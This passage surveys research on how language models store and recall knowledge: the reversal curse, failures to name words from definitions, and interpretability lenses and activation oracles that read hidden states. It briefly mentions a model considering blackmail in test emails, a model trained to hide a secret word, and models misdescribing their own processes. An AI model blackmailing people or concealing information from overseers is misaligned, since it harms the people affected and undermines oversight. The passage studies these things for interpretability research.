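A model could learn something about a fact and still answer wrongly, so they also measured the probability of the correct name after its description and compared it with the probability of another name from the training sentences. The other name should come from those sentences because training makes all the names in them more probable. In twelve runs at four model sizes, they found no significant difference. With only thirty facts per run, they could have missed a small effect, but the correct name was slightly less probable than the other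 one in eleven of the runs, so there is no hint of learning.

More training data and different training settings didn't help, and Llama-1 failed in the same way. Yet the models could easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so they can follow the logic. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also finds that word order is the problem, not a failure to understand inverse relations such as husband and wife. When the training data included facts in both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions.

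The figures for real celebrities are better known but weaker evidence. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs, it named the child 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Testing only pairs it had already got right in the other direction makes the gap look larger. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to avoid questions about private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training were still much better at naming the parent than the child. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text mentions Mary Lee Pfeiffer before her son, Tom Cruise.

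### What training on "A is B" changes

When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, it learns to predict "the director of" and the film's title from her name. It also learns to predict her name, but only from the text before the sentence. It never has to predict her name from the description, which answering the reverse question requires.

In probability theory, one direction determines the other once the overall frequencies are known:

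p(A given B) = p(B given A) · p(A) / p(B)

A language model computes p(A given B) directly from the words of B, with whatever weights that computation uses, rather than by applying this rule.

The smallest possible model shows why those weights stay the same. Suppose it reads one name s and looks up a score W(t, s) in a table for each possible next name t. When the model reads A and the right answer is B, the loss depends only on the entries W(t, A), so the gradient is 0 for all the others. Training raises W(B, A) and lowers the other scores that follow A. The scores that follow B do not change, so every name remains equally likely there. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues that the same thing happens in a simplified one-layer transformer, where the probability of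 B after A approaches 1 but the probability of A after B never exceeds that of a random guess.

In a real network, A and B share weights, so an update for one could affect the other. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training changes the representation of A to include information about B. Changing the representation of B to include information about A would also make sense, but it wouldn't lower the loss on this sentence.

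This makes the reversal curse different from Garcia's counting errors, which better digit rows can correct. After "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the hidden state may contain no trace of Daphne Barrington. If so, no change to the output head would help. Berglund and colleagues measured only outputs, so their experiment doesn't rule out that the name is present in the hidden state but the output head fails to read it. The case that the model never stored the link from description to name rests mainly on the training argument.

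### Missing or hard to recall?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that models encode reverse facts but have difficulty recalling them. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appears. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, these models could not recall 25% to 33%. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to write the answer, but no harder when it chose from a list.

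These results are compatible with a link that runs only from subject to object. The subject comes first in these articles, so the test for encoding checks only that direction. Multiple-choice questions let the model work in the same direction. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on "A is B" can answer some reversed questions when given the options.

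Reasoning before the answer recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. A model can reason its way to a reverse answer without a reverse link, by writing out several bands and checking each one in the forward direction. On the invented celebrities, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that fine-tuned models failed to reverse the facts even with several attempts. Models trained to reason first had some success, and models that could read the facts in the prompt did best.

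### Names and the things they stand for

Despite the training argument, a transformer might learn the general rule for reversing facts from other facts that it sees in both directions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, tested this with synthetic data in which every person and every relation was a single symbol with its own vector. The training data gave each fact in both directions for some people and in only one direction for others. They then tested the model on the missing direction.

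Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right person always comes first and 0.5 if that person always comes second. Ordinary transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. These scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun report the best test score from any point in training. But when they gave each person a name of two tokens, like a first and a last name, with ten people sharing each token, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

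Wang and Sun offer two explanations. One is that models represent the same person inconsistently. A model forms one representation in its lower layers when it reads a name, and another in its upper layers when it is about to write the name. Nothing in ordinary training makes the two match, so a fact about Mary Stone as the subject of a sentence may not be connected to Mary Stone as an answer.

The other is entanglement, which means that learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about another. Let α and β be the activations from which one layer builds the representations of persons a and b, and let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss for those representations. With a learning rate of η, one training step changes the representation of a by

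Δa = −η (‖α‖² g_a + (α · β) g_b)

The second term comes entirely from b. If α and β have length 1 and a dot product of 0.5, half of the update meant for b also goes into a. Similar names are likely to produce similar activations, and the interference builds up from layer to layer.

To test the first explanation, Wang and Sun trained models to predict the representation of the answer instead of the tokens of its name. The models could then reverse many facts. They did worse with more layers or when more people shared each name token, as the second explanation predicts. Adding a memory layer that stores each name almost separately improved the results considerably, but it did not help a model that still predicted name tokens. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the main obstacle in this setting. Neither change is a practical fix yet, because the researchers had to specify where the network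 represented each person, and every name belonged to exactly one person.

### Supplying the missing direction

The most direct remedy is to train the model on facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but chosen pieces such as names left intact. They argue that more web text alone can't solve the problem, because most facts are rare. A fact that appears only a few times may well appear in only one order.

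A different training task can have a similar effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. After learning facts with the name first, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly, while Llama got none right.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept next-token training and never showed the model a reversed fact. They added training sentences that seem uninformative, such as "The name of Alice is Alice".

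A table with two rows and two columns is enough to show why this could work. Let y be the weight from A to B, x the weight from B to A, and w and z the weights from A and B to themselves. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analyse, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size. For this table it is

√(w² + x² + y² + z² + 2|wz − xy|)

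If training only requires y = 1, the norm is smallest when the other three weights are 0, so B has no link to A. If the identity sentences also require w = z = 1, the norm becomes √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The minimum-norm solution now includes a link from B to A that no training sentence required. After B, the model then scores A and B equally, so the relation word has to determine which one it outputs. The proof makes this possible by assuming that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband".

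On a real model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Ma and colleagues raised accuracy on 100 invented couples from near zero to almost 40%. Plain identity sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" failed because they taught the model to copy, so it answered "Bob" when asked for the name of Bob's wife. Replacing them with sentences such as "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" brought accuracy to 6%, and most of the gain came from adding sentences such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob". Accuracy also depended on the names. It was 100% when people had short numbers for names and 7% when they had long names such as Annaliese. This fits Wang and Sun's results, because using short numbers is close to giving each person a single symbol.

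### One stored fact or two

Masked diffusion language models, which learn by restoring randomly blanked-out tokens, are less prone to the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that "A is B" sometimes becomes "[blank] is B" in training, so the model has to restore A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete, because the reversed question has the form "B is [blank]", an arrangement that never appeared in training.

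In their one-layer model, a token B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A at a blank in position i:

α_ij · Y_AB

Y_AB measures how strongly B supports A, regardless of B's position. The attention weight α_ij depends on the two positions, i and j. Training on "[blank] is B" increases Y_AB, and the model uses the same value to fill in "B is [blank]", as long as the blank still attends to B. This works only if the model's positional encoding affects only attention.

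Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters in one order only, then tested them on the reverse order. Masked diffusion models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on the length of the sequence, and next-token models were right 0% of the time. At a length of 10, switching to a position encoding that alters the tokens' own vectors reduced the diffusion models' accuracy from 43.1% to 11.5%, while switching to one that only subtracts a penalty for distance from the attention scores raised it to 99.8%. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the right answer to reversed questions rose steadily during one-way training but stayed below the probability for questions in the trained order.

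Even here, the model uses a separate weight for each direction of inference. Restoring A from B trains Y_AB, and restoring B from A trains Y_BA, regardless of the order in which A and B appear.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) reach a similar conclusion about larger models. They used BERT-Large, an older model that restores masked words, and Gemma-3-4B, which they trained to complete sentences after reading a copy with parts blanked out. On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly and Gemma-3-4B answered 45.0%, while accuracy with ordinary next-token training stayed near zero. When they never blanked out A, accuracy fell to 0%.

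Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart in both models. In Gemma, a linear classifier could not tell whether a change in activations was between a fact and its reverse or between two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mainly confused reversals with changes between facts about the same entity. They infer that the models store the two directions as separate entries.

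The distances alone are weak support for this. The researchers took the activations just before the model wrote B in one case and A in the other, and those activations would differ even if both answers came from one stored link. The classifier is a better test, although the researchers acknowledge that it can't detect a nonlinear connection.

They also conclude that a model can reverse a fact only if training makes it predict A from B. The identity bridge is at least a partial exception. Its training data includes Alice's name as an answer only to a question that already contains it, but when given Bob's name, the model still answers with Alice's more than a third of the time.

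### Failing to name a word 21 times

A model may explain a dictionary word such as "unilateralism" correctly and still fail to produce it from its definition. When people have a word on the tip of their tongue, they can't say it but would recognise it and can often guess its first letter. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested whether models have similar partial knowledge of words they fail to produce.

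The experiment used 1,503 English nouns and 903 Chinese words. Qwen2.5-72B reworded their dictionary definitions so that models could not rely on having memorised them. Six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters tried to name each word from its reworded definition 21 times, once with greedy decoding and 20 times with random sampling. A model failed on a word only if none of its attempts gave the word or an accepted synonym. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder by design.

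As with the facts that Gekhman and colleagues' models never wrote in 1,000 samples, repeated failure to produce a word doesn't prove that the word is missing. With only 20 samples, it doesn't even prove that the word is very improbable, because a model with a 5% chance of producing the right word on each sample has a 36% chance of missing it in all 20.

Next, the models had to pick the word from four options, shown in four different orders. Xia and colleagues call a word recognised if the model picked it in at least three orders, and unrecognised if it picked it in at most one. Among the failures, recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

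Recognizing the right word is easier than naming it because the model can start from each option and check whether its meaning fits. Multiple choice hides the reversal curse for the same reason. To test how often models would choose a word by this check alone, the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that came close to the definition. The models consistently picked this replacement in 28% to 41% of cases. They picked the right word 48 to 61 points more often when it was available, but some of that difference must arise because the right word fits the definition better.

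### One letter

The more informative test uses no options. After a model had failed 21 times, Xia and colleagues gave it the definition again with the word's first letter, or first character for Chinese words, and took 20 more samples. For comparison, they also took 20 new samples from the original prompt without the hint, which they call a matched retry. The table shows how often the right word appeared at least once.

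| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Matched retry, no hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Giving the correct first letter as a hint helped every model in both languages. One definition described the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times, though it picked "unilateralism" from the four options regardless of their order. When told that the word begins with u, it wrote "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It never wrote that word in the 20 samples without a letter or the 20 with a wrong letter.

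A hint could also help by showing which of several suitable words the researchers wanted. Three annotators checked the English failures and confirmed that 330 of 640 definitions fit only one word. For those definitions, the correct letter raised accuracy on the retry by 50.5 percentage points, compared with 50.3 for all the failures, so ambiguity doesn't explain the effect.

The hint also worked for words the models had not recognised. In English, the models produced 49.1% of these words with the hint, compared with 62.8% of the words they had recognised. Multiple choice is therefore a rather poor test of which words a model knows.

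### Retrieval or constrained search

The letter might help the model retrieve a word it has stored for this meaning, or the model might search through words beginning with u until it finds one that fits. Xia and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving hints for other targets.

When the hint was the first letter or character of an invented word, the models produced that word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases. When the hint came from a decoy, a real word that was not a correct answer, they produced the decoy 14% to 21% of the time in English and 11% to 29% in Chinese. With the correct hint for the same definitions, they produced the right word 53% to 73% of the time in English and 20% to 46% in Chinese. The models are therefore not just assembling strings that look like words. But a search through real words would give the same results,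 since it would never reach an invented word, would reach a badly fitting decoy less often, and would look among the wrong words when given a wrong letter.

The search account cannot as easily explain a comparison between the right word and decoys that fit the definition equally well. In English, the hint produced the right word 61.8% of the time and the decoy 32.9%. This is some evidence for retrieval, but it rests on only 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. In Chinese, the figures were 32.0% and 30.8%, which is no evidence for retrieval.

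The search explanation also predicts that a first-letter hint should help more when fewer words begin with that letter. The hint worked 65.3% of the time for the rarest third of first letters and 56.1% for the most common third, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The results might be explained without either process as a separate step. Suppose a model gives "isolationism" a probability of 0.95, "unilateralism" 0.002 and all other words beginning with u 0.0005 together. Without a hint, "unilateralism" would appear in 20 samples only about 4% of the time. If the letter only rules out words that don't begin with u, the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 0.002/0.0025, or 80%, on every sample. Xia and colleagues would count this as a word the model has available. They don't report how probable the right words were before the hint. Those probabilities would test this explanation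 directly, and they can be computed because the models' weights are open.

### Why the reversal curse is not enough

Producing a word from its definition resembles recalling a fact in reverse, so the reversal curse may contribute to the models' original failures to name words. The models correctly defined 78% to 96% of the words they could name, but only 39% to 81% of those they recognised but could not name, and 15% to 47% of those they could neither name nor recognise.

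However, the curse can't explain why the first-letter hint works. In the experiment with invented celebrities, the description made the right name no more probable than any other. If a definition were just as uninformative, the model would have to guess among all the words with the right first letter. In this test, a typical first letter begins about 900 to 2,800 English words, so 20 random guesses would succeed at most about 2% of the time. The model actually succeeded 61.6% of the time, so the definition must help it find the word.

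Xia and colleagues also argue this by comparing the correct letter, the wrong letter and the retry on the same words. Any missing association is missing in all three conditions, so they conclude that it can't cause the difference between them. This is slightly too strong, because a model with links only from words to meanings could still search through the words beginning with u and check each one. The reversal curse could then explain why the model failed at first, and the search would explain why the letter helped.

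A similar hint barely helped on 300 questions about capitals, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. It recovered 2.0% of the answers that models had recognised but not produced, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint. Most of the failures were probably arithmetic, since each model failed on 96 to 101 questions and 90 of the 300 were multiplications. The first digit of a product is little help with the others, so this result may not be evidence that words are special.

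### The Chinese result under stricter tests

Xia and colleagues made the recognition test harder by choosing wrong options closer in meaning to the definition and also requiring the model to define the word correctly. In the four models that took both tests, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised failures fell from 10.0 to 3.9 in English and from 4.3 to 1.7 in Chinese. When they counted every word that didn't clearly pass both tests as unrecognised, recognised failures still outnumbered unrecognised ones in English (a ratio of 1.7) but not in Chinese (0.65).

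Some of the weakness in Chinese may come from the materials. The researchers took the definitions from a Taiwanese dictionary and converted them to simplified characters, but they took the word frequencies from mainland China. Llama-3.1-8B also gave acceptable definitions for only 78% of the Chinese words it could name, so the definition test was unreliable for that model. Leaving it out raises the ratio from 1.7 to 2.05. None of this affects the 30-point gain from the first character, which doesn't depend on how strictly recognition is defined.

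### What the models report

Xia and colleagues also let the models reply that they knew a word but couldn't retrieve it, or that they didn't know it, instead of naming one. If these reports were informative, the models would give the first reply more often for words they recognised. When the researchers asked directly after rejecting a wrong answer, the odds of that reply were 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50). In the "unilateralism" case, Qwen2.5-72B replied that it didn't know the word.

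The number of claims to have a word on the tip of the tongue depended mostly on the model. Across 14 models given the same English definitions in a new conversation, it ranged from 4 for Gemma-3-27B to 1,468 for Mistral-7B.

Other measurements could predict whether a model would fail, but not the kind of failure. The spread of the model's 20 sampled answers predicted failure with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.81, a probe on its hidden states with 0.58 to 0.72, and its stated confidence that it would recognise the word with only 0.50 to 0.59. The probe may just detect that a word is difficult, because the average failure rate of the other five models was a better predictor than any probe, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93.

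No measurement reliably separated recognised from unrecognised failures. This is less surprising, because each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English words and produced about half of them when given the first letter, so it had probably learned many of them.

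## Tools that translate hidden states into words

Asking a model is a poor way to learn what its hidden states contain, because models that failed to name a word could not reliably report whether they would recognise it. A probe works better, but it detects only the property it was trained to detect. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate a hidden state into words without requiring the user to choose a property in advance. Some score every token in the vocabulary, and others use a second language model to write a description.

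### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose hidden states have two entries, a middle layer represents a spider as (1, 0), and the output row for "spider" is (0, 1). The later layers move the first entry to the second position, so the model can output "spider", but the logit lens gives the word a score of 0 at the middle layer.

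The Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring what the later layers do. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position i alters the final state at position i and at every later position j. To a first approximation, the alteration is the change multiplied by a matrix of partial derivatives, known as a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over pairs of positions in 1,000 texts:

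J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,j / ∂h_ℓ,i], with j ≥ i

They then apply the output head to the converted state. Leaving aside the final rescaling, token t gets the score

w_t · (J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the formula is the logit lens. In the example, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "spider" scores 1. The same formula gives each token a lens vector at each layer, J_ℓᵀ w_t, the direction that raises the token's score on average.

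Averaging a state's effects over many texts separates what the state generally makes the model likely to say from what it does in one text. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the representation of a spider should make "8" more likely. Averaged over many texts, strengthening the same representation should mainly make "spider" more likely. However, an effect that occurs only in rare contexts almost vanishes from the average, and opposite effects cancel out.

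Including later positions in the lens also matters. After "Michael Jordan", the next token is unlikely to be "basketball", but the word may well come up later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes this point in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited reviews by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

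The tuned lens also fits a conversion for each layer, but the target is the model's final prediction, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network, while the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known unstated step. The Jacobian lens recovered the step best on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two.

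### Swapping one concept for another

Most of the experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed Anthropic model. In the first third of the model's layers, the lens shows little that a person can interpret. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, it often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. In the last layers, it shows the next token instead.

When the researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. They removed the hidden state's component along the lens vector for "Soccer" and added one of equal size along the vector for "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fit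 the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Lens vectors make up only part of how a model represents a concept. To isolate that part, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. For the naming test, they took the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector as a sum of a few lens vectors and called this sum its J-space component. The component accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance in the naming test and about 10% to 15% in the reasoning test. The table shows how often each kind of swap worked.

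| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Everything else in the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming result is partly to be expected from how lens vectors are defined. A word's lens vector is the direction that makes the model more likely to output that word. Once the researchers have removed those directions from a concept vector, the remainder should have little average effect on the word's score.

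The reasoning result is stronger evidence, because the lens vector for "spider" is not defined by its effect on "8". The vector could still contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap might change the answer directly. But swapping the unstated step took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 uses the step to compute the answer.

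Nanda could not confirm this on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related. His versions of the tests on multilingual prompts and typing errors succeeded, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, possibly because he made mistakes or because Qwen is the weaker model.

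### Removing what the lens can read

To test how much the model depends on this content, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for tokens the model was about to write, so that the removal would affect its reasoning rather than its output.

Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. With the widest band of layers, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Its translations, summaries and trivia answers fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on arithmetic word problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read them back.

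The study describes the abilities that survive the removal as automatic and counts the recall of single facts among them, but the trivia result fits this poorly. The removal spared tasks where the prompt supplies the possible answers or a passage containing the answer, and hurt tasks where the model has to produce something new. It may therefore mainly impair the model's ability to produce words that aren't in the prompt.

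### Information in use that the lens does not show

A model can use information that never appears in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters the current line contains, but the lens showed no numbers during this task. Replacing every lens vector for a number in the forties with the vector for a number in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the width of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S".

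The model evidently has the count in both cases, but only the question puts it into a form that the lens can decode. Unlike in Garcia's counting errors, the model here can report the number when asked.

A similar test with language is less convincing. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the lens vectors for Spanish and French. The model then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, so the model could still use the unaltered passage to determine which language to write.

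Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work from Anthropic on addition as an example of a model wrongly describing a process it uses. The model's explanation of its method had little to do with how it had reached the sum.

Together, lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden states. But a component's share of the variation can differ greatly from its share of the information, so this doesn't mean that the model can't access 90% of the information.

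### The workspace analogy

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace in the human brain. According to global workspace theory, specialised systems in the brain share a small amount of information that we can talk about and reason with, while most other processing goes on without our awareness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see many parallels, but point out that the brain keeps its workspace active through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers.

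Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection, object that the theory describes a workspace that coordinates separate modules, but the study does not show that Claude has such modules. Nanda takes no strong position on the analogy. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and to show others that play no part, so he would use it to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them. The results of the swaps do not depend on whether the analogy holds.

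### Where the lens depends on the vocabulary

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can't show a whole word or phrase that takes more than one token. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and a person had to guess the rest of the word.

The concepts the lens can show therefore depend on how a model splits text. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and two colleagues found that the lens shows such tokens where a sentence is ambiguous. When they steered Qwen away from the directions for these tokens, it became worse at recognising puns such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Removing the directions had little effect, so their role is uncertain. An English model may represent the same concept but have no single token for it, in which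 case the lens could not show it.

Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words, including long ones. For each word, Claude writes passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w and compute

(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant. The result is in effect a linear probe for "the model is about to say this word". It reads words of one to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens gets much worse as words get longer. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer, and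 someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The oracle lens needs no such list because a trained model proposes the phrases. A second model converts them into templates, and training rewards the first model when the templates add up to something close to the hidden state. On the emails, the lens produced "blackmail him by revealing". Its phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight.

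Even with longer phrases, the Jacobian lens has a more basic limit because it reads everything through the output rows. At the final layer, J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so the lens is the output head. If the digit rows barely pick up the count, as Garcia found in Qwen3-8B, the lens at that layer ranks the digits exactly as the model does and makes the same errors. In Claude, Gurnee and colleagues tried swapping countries, months, animals and number words across sixteen kinds of question. At normal strength, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and swaps of number words did poorly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that differ from the lens vectors for the number tokens.

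### Lens strength and probe accuracy

A lens may still show where an answer is stored when it can't show what the answer is. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had to reason their way through a grid with walls. They collected several hundred tokens related to direction, such as "left" and its translations, and defined the loudness of direction at a position as

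log Σ_v p_lens(v)

where the sum runs over those tokens and p_lens is the probability that the Jacobian lens gives each one. They then trained probes to predict whether the model would go up, down, left or right if it had to stop reasoning and answer at that position.

The probes were more accurate where direction was louder. A linear probe trained on random positions in GPT-OSS-20B was 75.1% accurate at the loudest positions and 65.5% accurate at random ones, where guessing would give 25%. For Qwen, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. The pattern persisted when direction words and their neighbours were excluded, so the probes were not just detecting words like "left" in the text. The loudness of words about the grid's layout did not predict accuracy in the same way.

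On its own, the lens could hardly tell the directions apart. At the loudest layer, the action word it ranked highest was correct 26.6% of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2% for Qwen. Probes trained and tested on loud positions reached 80.0% and 50.3%. The lens shows that the model is dealing with direction, but identifying which direction takes a trained probe. The test may slightly understate the lens's accuracy, because it compared only the tokens for the four actions and ignored other words for the same directions.

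The labels came from the model's own forced answers, so the probes might have been reading an answer the model was about to give. Dimofte and colleagues therefore also trained probes to tell whether the goal lay to the left or the right, using labels from the map. In GPT-OSS-20B, these probes' accuracy rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of positions to 91% in the loudest. The goal's location still influences the model's next move, so the two signals aren't fully separate. Choosing a layer by loudness was not clearly better than taking one in the middle.

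### Descriptions written by a language model

A lens returns separate words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", and a person has to work out how they relate. A language model can write whole sentences about a hidden state if researchers insert the state into its computation in place of a token's vector. In Patchscopes, which needs no training, the model completes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" with a hidden state inserted. In latent interpretation tuning, researchers first train the describing model to answer questions about inserted states.

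Fluent answers don't show that the describer learned anything from the hidden state. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from prompting. They used a common test in which the model under study reads a text and the describer uses that model's hidden states to answer a question, such as which currency a country uses. They compared the describers with a model that received the text but no hidden states. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

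| Source of the answer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ministral-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38 | 27 |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 64 | 61 |
| Text only | 64 | 68 |

The input text is enough to do well on this test, so a good score can't show that a describer reports what the model under study knows. A describer could recover the word "Japan" from the hidden states and supply "yen" from its own knowledge. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from hidden states. A second model that saw only the reconstructions did about as well as latent interpretation tuning on most of the tasks.

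A better test requires facts that the describer hasn't learned. Li and colleagues trained a model on invented people with attributes such as favourite foods and sports, then tested whether two describers could recover facts about them from the model's hidden states. When a person's attributes matched what the name suggested, one describer, latent interpretation tuning, gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. When the attributes were invented too, both describers scored zero.

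The describers scored zero again in a follow-up where Li and colleagues first trained them on the same kind of invented facts. A linear probe got 25% right, compared with 10% for guessing, so the hidden states did contain some of the information. But the probe chose among at most ten labels, while the describers had to write the answer within 20 tokens, so part of the gap comes from comparing restricted choice with free generation. Scoring the describers on the same list of labels would show how large that part is.

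Newer describers have had broader training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models trained to answer any question about another model's hidden states. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it describes. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training combines conversations about hidden states, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the positions the states come from.

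In one test, the oracle had to extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at it but never say it. The oracle can't know the word from its own training, which answers part of Li and colleagues' objection, but it could still reconstruct the hints and guess the word from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this problem text inversion and notes that it makes oracles hard to evaluate. The natural comparison is with a model that reads only the hints.

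An oracle has its own hidden states and output head, so it can fail in the same ways as the model it describes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between a concept being present in a hidden state and the oracle being able to put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes a warning from the oracle's developers that it "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low".

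### Asking a model about a concept placed in its states

A model might also describe its own hidden states, but it is hard to know whether the description is right. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addresses this by adding a known concept to the hidden states. For example, he subtracts the hidden states for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters. He adds the difference to the model's hidden states while telling it that someone may have injected a thought, and asks whether it notices one.

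When given the capital-letters vector, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. The other models that succeeded did so less often.

An injected vector can push a model towards a word without the model detecting anything, so Lindsey asks the model whether it notices anything. If a researcher asks only what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then write the word the vector made more likely. To answer yes when a vector is injected and no when none is, the model needs some signal that its state is unusual. Lindsey did not identify that signal directly, and warns that the models may have invented the rest of what they said about the experience.

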